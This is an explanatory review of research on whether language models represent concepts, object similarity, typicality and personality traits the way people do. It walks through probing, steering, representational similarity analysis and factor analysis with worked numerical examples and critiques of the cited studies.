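# Humanlike concepts and personality structure in language models: the evidence, and whether training on human text produces them

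## What would it mean for a language model to be humanlike inside?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. People wrote most of the text it learns from, so training rewards whatever helps predict what a person would say next, including how people sort objects, what they feel, and how different kinds of characters behave. Researchers can record every number the network computes, so they can look for these patterns inside it and compare them with psychologists' measurements of people. Whether a model counts as humanlike depends on whether one compares its answers or how it reaches them, because it may give the same answer as a person through a process no person would use.

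### Training, activations and directions

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network receives a large body of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as a half-written recipe. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or a problem solver by training it further on sample dialogues, replies that raters preferred, or tasks whose solutions a program can check. Many of the models researchers examine have gone through both stages, so a humanlike feature in one of them could come from either.

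While a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each of its layers, the successive stages of the network. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares the trait structure of human ratings with that of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, whose activations each have 3,584 entries. One can treat each of these activations as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A direction, or vector, is a line in that space along which one concept or trait varies. To find a direction for warmth, for example, a researcher can average the activations over many warm replies and subtract the average over many cold ones.

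A probe is a simple classifier or projection that reads a property from activations. Once researchers have a direction for the property, they can probe a new activation by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products. In steering, they add some multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

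Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, went through all of these steps with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted it to answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and to explain each answer briefly, which gave every character five trait scores and a self-description. They then prompted the model with the self-descriptions and ten general questions, and recorded the activations at every layer. For each trait and layer, they fitted the equation s = w·a + b, where s is a trait score, a is the average activation for characters with that score, b is a constant, and the fitted weights w are the direction.

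These directions worked well as probes, cleanly separating adjectives that go with a trait from adjectives that go against it, especially in the middle and late layers. They were less reliable for steering. The steering rule is h → h + αw, where h is the activation, w is the direction and α is the strength, and the output became gibberish when α went beyond about ±0.4. Within that range, steering changed which statements about sociability the model picked from a list of ten, but it had little effect on open-ended writing, and other material in the prompt could easily override it. The trait scores also came from the model itself, so a successful probe here shows agreement with the model's own scoring of the characters, not with what people think of them.

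### Four kinds of likeness

Someone who calls a model humanlike may be making any of four claims. The weakest is that the model gives the same answers as people, such as picking the same odd one out of three objects as most people do. The second is that it arranges concepts the same way, so that items people treat as similar are close together in the model's activations and items people treat as opposed are apart. The third claim is stronger. It is that concepts play the same role in the model as in people, so that a change in the model's internal state for fear, for example, alters its behavior in roughly the way fear alters a person's. The fourth is that the model gets from question to answer through the same intermediate steps as a person.

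Addition shows why the same answers do not imply the same procedure. A schoolchild asked for 47 + 38 adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 85. A program with a stored table of all ten thousand sums of two numbers below 100 gets 85 by looking it up. When the child adds correctly, the two give the same answer to every sum in that range, so correct answers alone can't show which procedure produced them. But the child is slower on sums with a carry and makes characteristic mistakes on them, while the program takes the same time on every sum. They also differ outside that range. Given 147 + 38, the child can carry as before, but the program has no entry to look up.

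The four claims do not form a ladder either. Two children may use exactly the same method and still disagree, because one of them misremembers 7 + 8. Arrangement and role can come apart too. Geng and colleagues are explicit that a matching geometry does not establish that the model uses it. The steering results of Frising and Balcells point the same way, since a trait direction that was easy to read off often did little to the model's free writing. (A failure to steer is weak evidence, though. The direction may simply have been the wrong handle on the right concept.)

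### Comparing two similarity matrices

Claims about arrangement are hard to test because nobody knows which of the thousands of numbers in each layer of a model should correspond to which of a person's neurons or questionnaire answers. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed a way around this problem for brain research. Researchers first record how alike each pair of items is within each system, then compare the two resulting tables. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set out the method in three steps: estimate the pattern of activity for each item, compute the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns, and correlate the resulting matrices. Their usual measure of dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between two patterns. Using similarities instead only flips the signs.

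As an example with invented numbers, suppose people have judged how alike four things are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a researcher has computed the same similarities from a model's activations. Each cell below gives the human figure first and the model's second.

| | dog | wolf | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 / 1 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.4 |
| wolf | | 1 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.4 |
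| car | | | 1 / 1 | 0.8 / 0.7 |
| bus | | | | 1 / 1 |

We use only the six pairs in the upper triangle, because the diagonal compares each item with itself and the lower half repeats the upper. The human figures for these pairs average 0.4 and the model's average 0.5. We subtract each average from its own six figures, then multiply the human and model deviations for each pair. These products add up to 0.37. The squared deviations add up to 0.64 for people and 0.24 for the model, so the correlation is 0.37 / √(0.64 × 0.24), or about 0.94. The model's higher average doesn't affect this result, because correlation measures whether the pairs that are relatively close for people are also relatively close for the model.

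The usual significance test for a correlation can't tell us whether 0.94 is more than luck would give, because the six entries are not independent. If the model's activation for "wolf" shifted, three of them would change at once. The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967, avoids this problem. It keeps the human matrix fixed, randomly reassigns the four labels of the model's matrix (moving rows and columns together, so that it remains a proper similarity matrix), and computes the correlation again. Four labels allow 24 orders. In this example the true order gives a higher correlation than any other, so the p-value is 1 in 24, about 0.04, which is the lowest possible with four items. With hundreds of items there are too many orders to try them all, so researchers draw a random sample of perhaps 10,000.

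The shuffles also show that the 0.94 comes almost entirely from the distinction between animals and vehicles. Eight of the 24 orders keep the two animals as one pair and the two vehicles as the other, and all eight give correlations of at least 0.79. The other sixteen all give correlations below zero. A table that holds 1 for two things of the same category and 0 for everything else correlates at 0.97 with the human figures, higher than the model does. A model that has only the broad categories right can therefore get a high matrix correlation with a tiny p-value, so a reader should always ask what the simplest table would have scored.

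Kriegeskorte and Kievit stress that a classifier can tell two classes apart under many different geometries, so a working probe for "animal" doesn't show how the animals are arranged relative to one another. People also have more than one arrangement, so "arranged as in people" is ambiguous unless the human measurement is specified. They describe a comparison of brain scans with explicit judgements of the same images. Activity in inferior temporal cortex, a region that handles object recognition, divided animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The explicit judgements did too, but they also divided human from nonhuman and natural from man-made.

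### Components, factors and congruence

A matrix of several hundred traits is too large to take in by eye, but two statistical methods can summarize it. Principal component analysis treats the items as a cloud of points and finds the line along which the cloud is most spread out. It then finds the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each line, called a component, accounts for a share of the total variance. If two components account for most of it, a two-dimensional map of the items loses little information. A researcher names each component by looking at which items sit at its two ends.

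However, the directions along which activations vary most are not always the ones a researcher wants. Frising and Balcells extracted these directions from model activations using singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis. They were nearly at right angles to the directions that predicted trait scores from the last token of the prompt.

Factor analysis makes the stronger assumption that many measures correlate because they depend on a few unobserved quantities, called factors. Each measure is a weighted sum of the factors plus a part unique to that measure, and the weights are called loadings. With a single factor, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. If "talkative" loads 0.8 on the factor and "assertive" loads 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.56. The analysis starts with a table of correlations between all the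 measures and finds the loadings that best reproduce it.

The researcher still has to decide how many factors to keep and how to rotate them. Rotation turns the axes to a position that is easier to interpret, without changing how well they fit the data. Some rotations keep the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotations let them correlate. The history of the Big Five shows that these decisions affect the results.

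To ask whether a factor in one sample is the same as a factor in another, researchers compute the congruence coefficient. For two lists of loadings x and y on the same measures, it is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Researchers usually consider similarity fair from about 0.85 and treat factors above 0.95 as equal. According to *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, proposed cut-offs have ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 and are mostly rules of thumb.

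The congruence coefficient resembles a correlation, but its formula does not subtract the averages, so it can make two sets of loadings look more alike than they are. For example, four adjectives might load 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on a factor in people, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model. The order is reversed and an ordinary correlation would be −1, but the congruence coefficient is 0.94. A high coefficient is therefore weaker evidence of similarity when every loading is positive and of middling size.

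### Where the structure of human traits comes from

Psychologists derived the best-known map of personality from the dictionary, not from a theory of the mind. The lexical hypothesis holds that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another will end up as single words in their languages. Goldberg's *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* traces this idea to Francis Galton in 1884. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and listed the words for human traits. Allport later called the list "a semantic nightmare". *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* (Johnson, 2023) puts its length at 17,953 words.

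Reducing the words to a small set of factors took decades. According to *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008), Raymond Cattell began in the 1940s with about 4,500 of the words and reduced them to 35 variables, largely because factor analysis of a larger set was too laborious at the time. He believed he had found a dozen factors, but others who reanalysed his correlations could not confirm them. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed data from eight samples and reported "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence".

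Goldberg describes how John Digman, who had favoured ten personality factors, came to favour five. While preparing a course, Digman rechecked several classic correlation tables and found clerical errors in two of Cattell's. He found that results from different studies matched strikingly well when he kept five factors, but not when he kept six or more.

Goldberg gave these factors the name "Big Five" in 1981, to mark how broad each of them is:

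- Extraversion sets talkative, assertive and active people against silent and reserved ones.
- Agreeableness sets kindness, trust and warmth against hostility and selfishness.
- Conscientiousness sets organisation and reliability against carelessness.
- Neuroticism covers nervousness and moodiness, and many authors score it the other way up, as emotional stability.
- Openness, which some authors call intellect and earlier ones called culture, sets imagination and curiosity against shallowness.

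Each factor summarizes a trait structure, meaning which traits go together across people and which oppose each other. For example, a factor can reflect that talkative people are more likely than average to be assertive.

It was reasonable to worry that the five factors were an accident of Cattell's 35 variables, and Goldberg tested this in a 1990 study by having participants rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. The same five factors emerged, and they changed little when he kept more than five. Results outside English are a little less consistent. In Dutch, the fifth factor leans towards unconventionality and rebelliousness. Goldberg himself called the disagreement over the fifth factor "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment". Geng and colleagues note that studies across languages also support a six-factor alternative named HEXACO.

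Other researchers studied what people assume about others. In 1946 Solomon Asch gave students short lists of traits describing an unknown person and found that swapping "warm" for "cold" greatly changed their impression. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg, Carnot Nelson and P. S. Vivekananthan looked for the structure behind such effects. In their study, which Fiske, Cuddy and Glick describe in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, undergraduates sorted 64 traits into groups they thought likely to occur in the same person. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities as closely as possible.

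The map had two main axes, nearly at right angles. One ran from socially good traits (sociable, good-natured, sincere) to their opposites, and the other from intellectually good traits (intelligent, skilful, persistent) to theirs. Later researchers call these axes warmth and competence. Fiske and colleagues argue that they are universal because people need to know whether a stranger means well and whether the stranger can act on those intentions.

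The five factors and the two axes come from different kinds of data, so the two counts don't conflict. The Big Five came from people's ratings of themselves or of somebody they knew. Rosenberg's students reported which traits they expected to find together, without describing anyone in particular. Goldberg collected both kinds of data for years, calling ratings of people "external" and judgements of similarity between words "internal". Across his analyses he kept finding variants of the Big Five, no two exactly alike. Researchers have long disputed how far raters' expectations about words influence their ratings of people, and the answer directly affects what a match with a language model could mean.

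Describing other people and describing oneself are also different measurements. In human data they often give similar results: when Goldberg compared self-ratings with peer ratings on 475 common adjectives, the factor structures were virtually indistinguishable. But that was a finding about people, and it could have turned out otherwise. Trait structure can change with who is being judged. Fiske and colleagues report that perceived warmth and competence are modestly positively correlated when people judge individuals, but often negatively correlated when they judge social groups. For example, raters see the rich as competent but cold and the old as warm but incompetent.

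The gap is wider for a language model than for a person. A person who fills in a questionnaire has a lifetime of conduct to report on, and acquaintances who can contradict the report. A model can describe a character from a novel, answer in that character's voice, or answer as the assistant it became in post-training, and nothing guarantees that the three sets of answers share a structure. The questionnaires that Frising and Balcells collected were worded as self-descriptions, but the model was describing Tony Soprano and 405 others.

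## Do language models group objects and words as people do?

Everyday objects make a cleaner test than personality questionnaires because a model that judges whether a hammer is more like a saw or a strawberry is not describing itself or speaking for a character. Psychologists have also collected millions of human judgements of this kind. Models generally sort things into the same broad groups as people, but they agree with people much less about how typical each member is of its group. Part of that disagreement comes from how researchers measured it.

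In an early study, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared language models with a database instead of with people. They compared the positions of 20,000 common English words in 21 models with positions computed from Wikidata, a public database that records facts as links between entities. They fitted a mapping from each model's space to the database's space on 16,000 of the words and tested it on the other 4,000. With the best model, OpenAI's ada-002, the correct entry was among the 50 nearest to the predicted position for more than 60% of the test words, compared with 1.25% expected by chance. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family, and results were better for words with a single meaning than for words with four or more.

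The machine-learning conference NeurIPS lists the work under a more cautious title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*. Another reason for caution is that Wikidata contains what its contributors chose to write down about the world, which may not match anyone's sense of which things are alike.

### The odd-one-out task

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, June 2025) compares models with people directly. It uses a task that psychologists had already used with people, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides context, so a participant may group the same two objects in one triplet and separate them in another.

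The objects came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 common objects with photographs. These objects can form about 1.06 billion different triplets. An earlier project had collected 4.7 million usable judgements from 12,340 people online, enough to cover about 0.44% of them. Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to two models. GPT-3.5, which takes only text, received the name and a short description of each object. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs, as people had.

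Any given pair of objects turns up in only about eight of the 4.7 million triplets, too few to measure its similarity by counting. The researchers therefore fitted a model of choice, named Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding, separately to the judgements of people, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. It gives every object a list of weights, none below zero, and each weight stands for how much of some property the object has. The similarity of two objects is their dot product, the same sum of products that a probe computes. The probability that a participant keeps objects i and j together and rejects k is then

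p(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

where x is an object's list of weights. Here is a triplet with invented weights on three properties.

| | food | red | vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| banana | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| fire engine | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The dot product of strawberry and banana is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and that of strawberry and fire engine is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. Banana and fire engine share no properties, so theirs is 0. The exponentials are 4.22, 2.46 and 1, which add up to 7.68. Dividing each by the total gives a 55% chance of keeping the two fruits together and rejecting the fire engine, a 32% chance of keeping the two red things together and rejecting the banana, and a 13% chance of rejecting the strawberry. If we delete the "red" column, the chance of rejecting the fire engine rises to 68% and the other two chances become 16% each.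 Du and colleagues deleted columns in this way to find which property mattered most for a given choice.

An algorithm fits the weights by starting with random values on 100 dimensions and adjusting them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the rule gave it, so a choice given 55% adds 0.60 and one given 13% adds 2.04. A small additional penalty on the sum of all the weights pushes most of them to zero, leaving each object with only a few properties. The algorithm isn't given categories such as food. The researchers name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects with the largest weights on it.

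### What the 66 dimensions have in common

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because an earlier analysis had found 66 in the human data, so the equal number is not a finding. Most dimensions fitted a single label (60 of GPT-3.5's, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of people's), and many of the models' dimensions represent the same categories as people's, such as animals, food, electronics and transport. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human one. That threshold is lenient, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance, but a correlation of 0.4 across 1,854 objects is well above what chance would produce.

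The dimensions also recovered everyday categories. The researchers took 1,112 objects from 18 categories, such as clothing, furniture and weapons, and assigned each object to the category whose average position was nearest. This put 83% of the objects in the right category using GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% using Gemini's and 87% using people's, compared with about 10% by chance.

The paper also tested how well the dimensions derived from each system's choices predicted that same system's choices on new triplets. The predictions were right 56.7% of the time for GPT-3.5, 63.4% for Gemini and 64.1% for people, where guessing would be right a third of the time. These figures show that a model's choices are orderly, but not that they match people's. An orderly model that disagreed with people about everything would score just as high. The figures should also be compared with the highest accuracy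 possible. If 67 people in 100 reject the fire engine, the best possible prediction is right 67% of the time, which is roughly the ceiling for the human data.

Agreement with people is easier to see in a smaller set of 48 objects, for which Du and colleagues collected judgements of every possible triplet. They turned the choices into similarity matrices and correlated each model's matrix with the human one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.51, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL 7B, which takes pictures, reached 0.70. Because both models are open, the researchers could also build a second matrix for each from its activations, using only the picture-processing part of Qwen. These matrices matched people less well, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.42 for Qwen. The two matrices of the same model correlated at only 0.55 for Llama and 0.38 for Qwen. Measuring how a model arranges objects from its choices can therefore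 give quite different results from measuring it from its activations.

The models differ from people most clearly on sensory properties. People's choices yielded dimensions for white, red and black, and for tubular and spherical shapes, which the models mostly lacked. The models also split categories more finely than people did. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock. GPT-3.5 lacked colour dimensions partly because it was given dictionary-style descriptions, and such a description of a mug doesn't give the colour of the mug in the photograph. But Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

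*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that models arrange colours, pitches and tastes in organised patterns in their middle layers, and that these patterns weaken in later layers. A model could therefore represent how colours relate to each other without using colour to compare objects such as a strawberry and a fire engine.

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people who had viewed about a thousand photographs of natural scenes. To place these new pictures on the 66 dimensions, they trained a regression on the features of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Then, within small spheres across each brain, they correlated the similarities between pictures in brain activity with the similarities on each set of dimensions. GPT-3.5's dimensions reached about 60% of the score of the human-derived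 ones, and Gemini's about 85%. In a second test, which predicted the activity at each point of the brain separately, GPT-3.5's dimensions reached 90% and Gemini's nearly equalled the human-derived ones. The match was best in regions that respond to scenes, bodies and faces. Because the regression predicted every set of dimensions from CLIP's features, some of the likeness between the sets may come from CLIP. CLIP can't explain all of it, because Gemini's dimensions matched those regions better than CLIP's own features did.

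### Concepts drawn from definitions

GPT-3.5 and Gemini had both been post-trained, so their results can't show that predicting text is enough to produce humanlike groupings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used only base models, chiefly Llama 3 70B, and took their measurements from the models' activations.

To obtain the model's representation of a concept, the researchers used a reverse dictionary. The prompt gives some descriptions, each followed by its word, and ends with a description without one. After "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model should produce "moon". The model forms an activation from this last description and uses it to predict the word, and the researchers treated that activation as the representation. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat",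 which could mean an animal or a club. With one example in the prompt, Llama produced the exact word for 79.5% of the THINGS objects it was tested on, and with 24 examples, for 89.5%.

A model might match descriptions to words by looking up memorised definitions, so Xu and colleagues planted a false example in the prompt. It paired the description they were about to ask about with a capital letter or a random word. When this was the only example, the model copied it. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word despite the false example. The model also largely kept the same arrangement of concepts as the number of examples grew. Its matrix of similarities between concepts with 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with the matrix from one example and at 0.97 with the matrix from 24.

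The researchers then compared these representations with static word vectors. One set came from FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that occur near it. They also tried sense vectors, which give a word a separate list for each of its dictionary meanings.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated similarity of word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
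| Human odd-one-out choices (accuracy) | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Category membership (accuracy) | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

The comparison is not quite even, because Llama received a description and FastText only a word. On the odd-one-out test, sense vectors alone make up about 6 of the 9 points between FastText and Llama, so most of Llama's lead there may come from knowing which meaning of the word is intended. That explanation fits the first row less well, because sense vectors close little of the gap there. The first row uses SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that separates likeness from association. Coffee and cup, for example, often occur together but are not alike, and methods that learn from neighbouring words tend to confuse association with likeness.

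Xu and colleagues also tested features, such as how fast or how large various animals are. They had human ratings for 52 pairs of a category and a feature, and the model's representations predicted the ratings with a median correlation of 0.82. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 pairs, and the model beat the best word vectors on most of them. It did worst on the age of clothing. These feature results are the strongest in the paper because matching how people order animals by speed, and their different order by size, is harder than matching a single overall similarity.

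Llama did worst on triplets where people had relied on colour or texture, as Du and colleagues' results would suggest. Xu and colleagues compare this with research on people blind from birth, who learn about colour mainly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's. Text may be a poor source of facts about colour and texture.

### Newer models on the same triplets

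E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested newer models, which take both text and pictures, against the same human judgements. They gave 453,642 triplets to three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The models had to answer at once in one condition and reasoned in writing first in another. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on human choices and written reasons based on the property that seemed to have driven each choice. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the model chose as people did.

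| Qwen3-VL | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| 8B | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| 30B | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

Random guessing would score 33.3%, and disagreement among people sets a ceiling of 68.7%. The largest model covered about a tenth of the distance between the two when it answered without reasoning first, and about 62% of it after reasoning. Google's Gemma 3 and the older Qwen2.5-VL, which the researchers tested with reasoning on a sixth of the triplets, scored 55.8% and 56.6%. So the gap that Du and colleagues saw has not closed in these models, and about 12 points of it remained even after training on human choices.

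On the 48 objects with complete data, Qwen2.5-VL's similarity matrix correlated with the human one at 0.73, close to its predecessor's 0.70. A correlation this high is compatible with 56.6% accuracy because the matrix averages over many choices, which partly cancels out disagreements on individual triplets.

Du and colleagues suggested that prompts could make models group things more as people do by naming the property people use, such as "red". Newer results from E and colleagues count against a simple version of this idea. When they told the 4B model which property had mattered most for each triplet, its agreement with people fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. Being told that people attended to colour, for example, was apparently not enough for the model to weigh colour as they do.

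Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested many more models on fewer objects. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions of the form "is X more like Y or Z?", using 128 objects from THINGS. They fitted a 30-dimensional map to each model's answers, then rotated and rescaled it to match the human map as closely as possible. Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, predicted a good match better than model size did. Several open models matched people better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring much lower on standard benchmarks.

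FastText did notably well in this comparison, despite its weak results in Xu and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different objects and measures, so their findings don't contradict each other outright, but a match is not necessarily due to the sophistication of a large model. Studdiford and colleagues also found that concrete objects and typical members of a category matched better, while words with several meanings matched worse.

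### Typical and untypical members

People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, even though they know both are birds. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured such differences for many categories and argued that people organise a category around its best examples instead of a strict definition.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised two of Rosch's studies and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Together, the three studies contain ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers compared the data with the internal representations of more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network).

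The researchers first tested whether the models group items into the same categories as people do. The k-means algorithm split the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, placing each item in the cluster whose average position was nearest. The researchers scored the overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model scored above chance. The average was about 0.45 for the vectors at the models' input, which don't yet depend on context, and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of static word vectors, came close to the large models. The open model OLMo-7B reached 80% of its final match after a tenth of its training.

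The models did worse on typicality. For each item, the researchers measured how close its vector was to the category name's ("robin" to "bird") and correlated the results with human typicality ratings. At the input layer, BERT's correlation was 0.38. Most models of the now-dominant kind, which predict the next token from the preceding ones, stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best did even worse on typicality than the input layer.

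What this result shows about the models depends on whether closeness to the category name is a fair measure of typicality. The input vector for "robin" is only the starting point of the model's computation, and a model can use information about robins even if that vector is not close to the one for "bird". *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's ratings of typicality correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64, and a 2021 study that tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.41. These studies used different models as well as different methods, but the spread fits what Du and colleagues found when they compared answers with activations. Shani and colleagues have shown that typicality is hard to read from distances between vectors, but they have not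 shown that models lack it.

### Compression against meaning

Shani and colleagues then asked whether models and people strike the same balance between two aims. A category saves effort by treating many things as one, but it loses whatever distinguishes them. The researchers scored any division of items X into categories C by

L = I(X;C) + β · D

where a lower score is better. The first term, complexity, is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. For N items it equals

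I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

where n is the size of each category and the sum runs over the categories. With four items in a single category it is 0, because the category tells us nothing about which item we have. With two categories of two it is 1 bit, and with a separate category for each item it is 2 bits.

The second term, D, is distortion, the average squared distance between an item and the average position of its category. It is large when a category holds items that lie far apart and zero when every item has its own category. The constant β sets how much distortion counts relative to complexity, and Shani and colleagues set it to 1.

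In an invented example, a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 5 and the salmon at 6. People group the three birds together and leave the salmon alone, which gives a complexity of 0.81 bits. The birds' average position is 2, and their squared distances from it are 4, 1 and 9. The salmon is alone in its group, so it adds no distortion. Distortion is therefore 14/4 = 3.5, and L is 4.31. K-means would instead group the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the salmon. Complexity rises to 1 bit, but distortion drops to 0.25, so L is only 1.25. The second grouping is far more efficient, although it separates the penguin from the other birds.

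In the real data, clusters computed from the models scored lower than the human categories at every cluster count the researchers tried. They conclude that models tend towards statistical compression, while people's categories have a richer and less efficient structure.

The example also shows why this result is weaker than it looks. The formula calculates distortion from positions in a model's space, but Rosch's participants supplied ratings, not coordinates. K-means looks for the clusters with the least distortion in that space. The human categories were never meant to fit it, so they start at a heavy disadvantage. Their worse score shows that people don't draw their categories around clusters in the model's space, but it doesn't measure how efficient those categories are by people's own standards.

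The original form of the method, the information bottleneck, guards against this. It compresses one variable while keeping as much information as possible about a second (*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, 2026). In studies of colour words, researchers represent the meaning of each colour chip as a spread of nearby colours, with a width based on human colour perception. A good set of colour words then lets a listener recover roughly which colour the speaker meant. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no second variable for birds and furniture, and they instead measured how close together the items in each category were. Their score therefore leaves out what a category is supposed to preserve, even though the category's efficiency depends on this.

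The researchers suggest that people seem inefficient because human categories serve purposes besides compression, such as generalising to new cases and reasoning about causes. For example, someone who learns that a penguin is a bird can infer that it hatched from an egg, even though it swims like a fish. This explanation is reasonable, and older research on concepts supports it, but the comparison doesn't test it. The closest the researchers came was checking whether models with better L scores also do better on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge. They found no reliable link, and the two correlation measures they used had opposite signs (−0.20 and 0.51).

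### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

Most research on categories concerns broad groups such as birds and furniture. Pedrotti and colleagues studied narrower ones, such as kinds of dog, hammer or fir tree. They asked 365 native Italian speakers to list as many kinds as they could for 187 everyday categories, which left 24,659 answers after cleaning. The researchers had not released the data before, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

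The researchers gave eight models the same task, including two that also take pictures. The first problem was that many of the answers named kinds that don't exist. Even for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, only 82% of the answers appeared in a large collection of Italian web text. Its inventions often copied the form of a real name. For example, it turned the real *abete rosso*, literally "red fir", into a "red California fir". It also listed chests of drawers for corridors and for toys, which are easy to picture but aren't established kinds.

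The researchers then compared the five kinds that came most readily to people with each model's top five. The best model, Mistral's NeMo, shared 24% of them on average, and the worst shared 10%. NeMo's overlap was higher for dogs. People gave Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever, while NeMo gave German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, Labrador and Siberian husky. Frequency in text doesn't explain the differences in any simple way. Five of the models had the bulldog in their top five, although it is rarer in the Italian web text than the chihuahua.

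A low overlap is hard to judge without knowing how much two separate groups of Italians would agree. The human lists are not very stable themselves. Pedrotti and colleagues ranked the same human answers by how many people gave each one and by how readily it came to mind. The two rankings had the same top answer for 77% of the categories, but the order of the top five was much less consistent.

The models did better at recognition than at production. Given up to ten kinds that people had listed, they picked the right category out of 187 between 84% and 98% of the time. This is partly because many Italian names contain the answer, as *abete di Natale* (Christmas tree) contains *abete* (fir). When the models chose among only 12 broader categories, such as plants and vehicles, accuracy fell to between 38% and 64%.

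The last test checked whether the models preferred the kind people thought of most readily over the one they thought of least readily. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of them, did so 73% of the time for categories with few kinds and 61% for categories with many (guessing would give 50%). It did better when the two kinds differed more in how readily people thought of them. So the models are sensitive to typicality at this level, but only roughly.

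### Why the groups can match when the order inside them does not

A model can group objects as people do without agreeing with them on how typical each object is of its group. Suppose people rate the robin 0.9, the sparrow 0.8 and the penguin 0.3 as examples of a bird, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If both rate every piece of furniture 0.1, the model separates birds from furniture perfectly but ranks the birds in the reverse order. To get the groups right, a model only has to keep the gaps between categories larger than the differences within them.

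Tests on a wide range of items mostly measure those gaps between categories, as the matrix correlation for dog, wolf, car and bus did. If 1,049 items were split evenly into 34 categories, only about 3% of pairs would fall within a category, and a random triplet would come from a single category only about once in 1,200 draws. A model could therefore score high on such a test and still get almost any result on typicality, so Shani and colleagues' findings don't contradict those of Du or Xu.

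It probably also matters that text offers more evidence about groups than about typicality. Birds and chairs do different things and take different verbs, so a great deal of writing depends on the difference between them, while much less depends on whether a robin is a better bird than a penguin. This would explain why old word vectors do so well on groups. It less clearly explains the weak results on typicality, since ChatGPT's ratings improved so much on earlier results from vectors.

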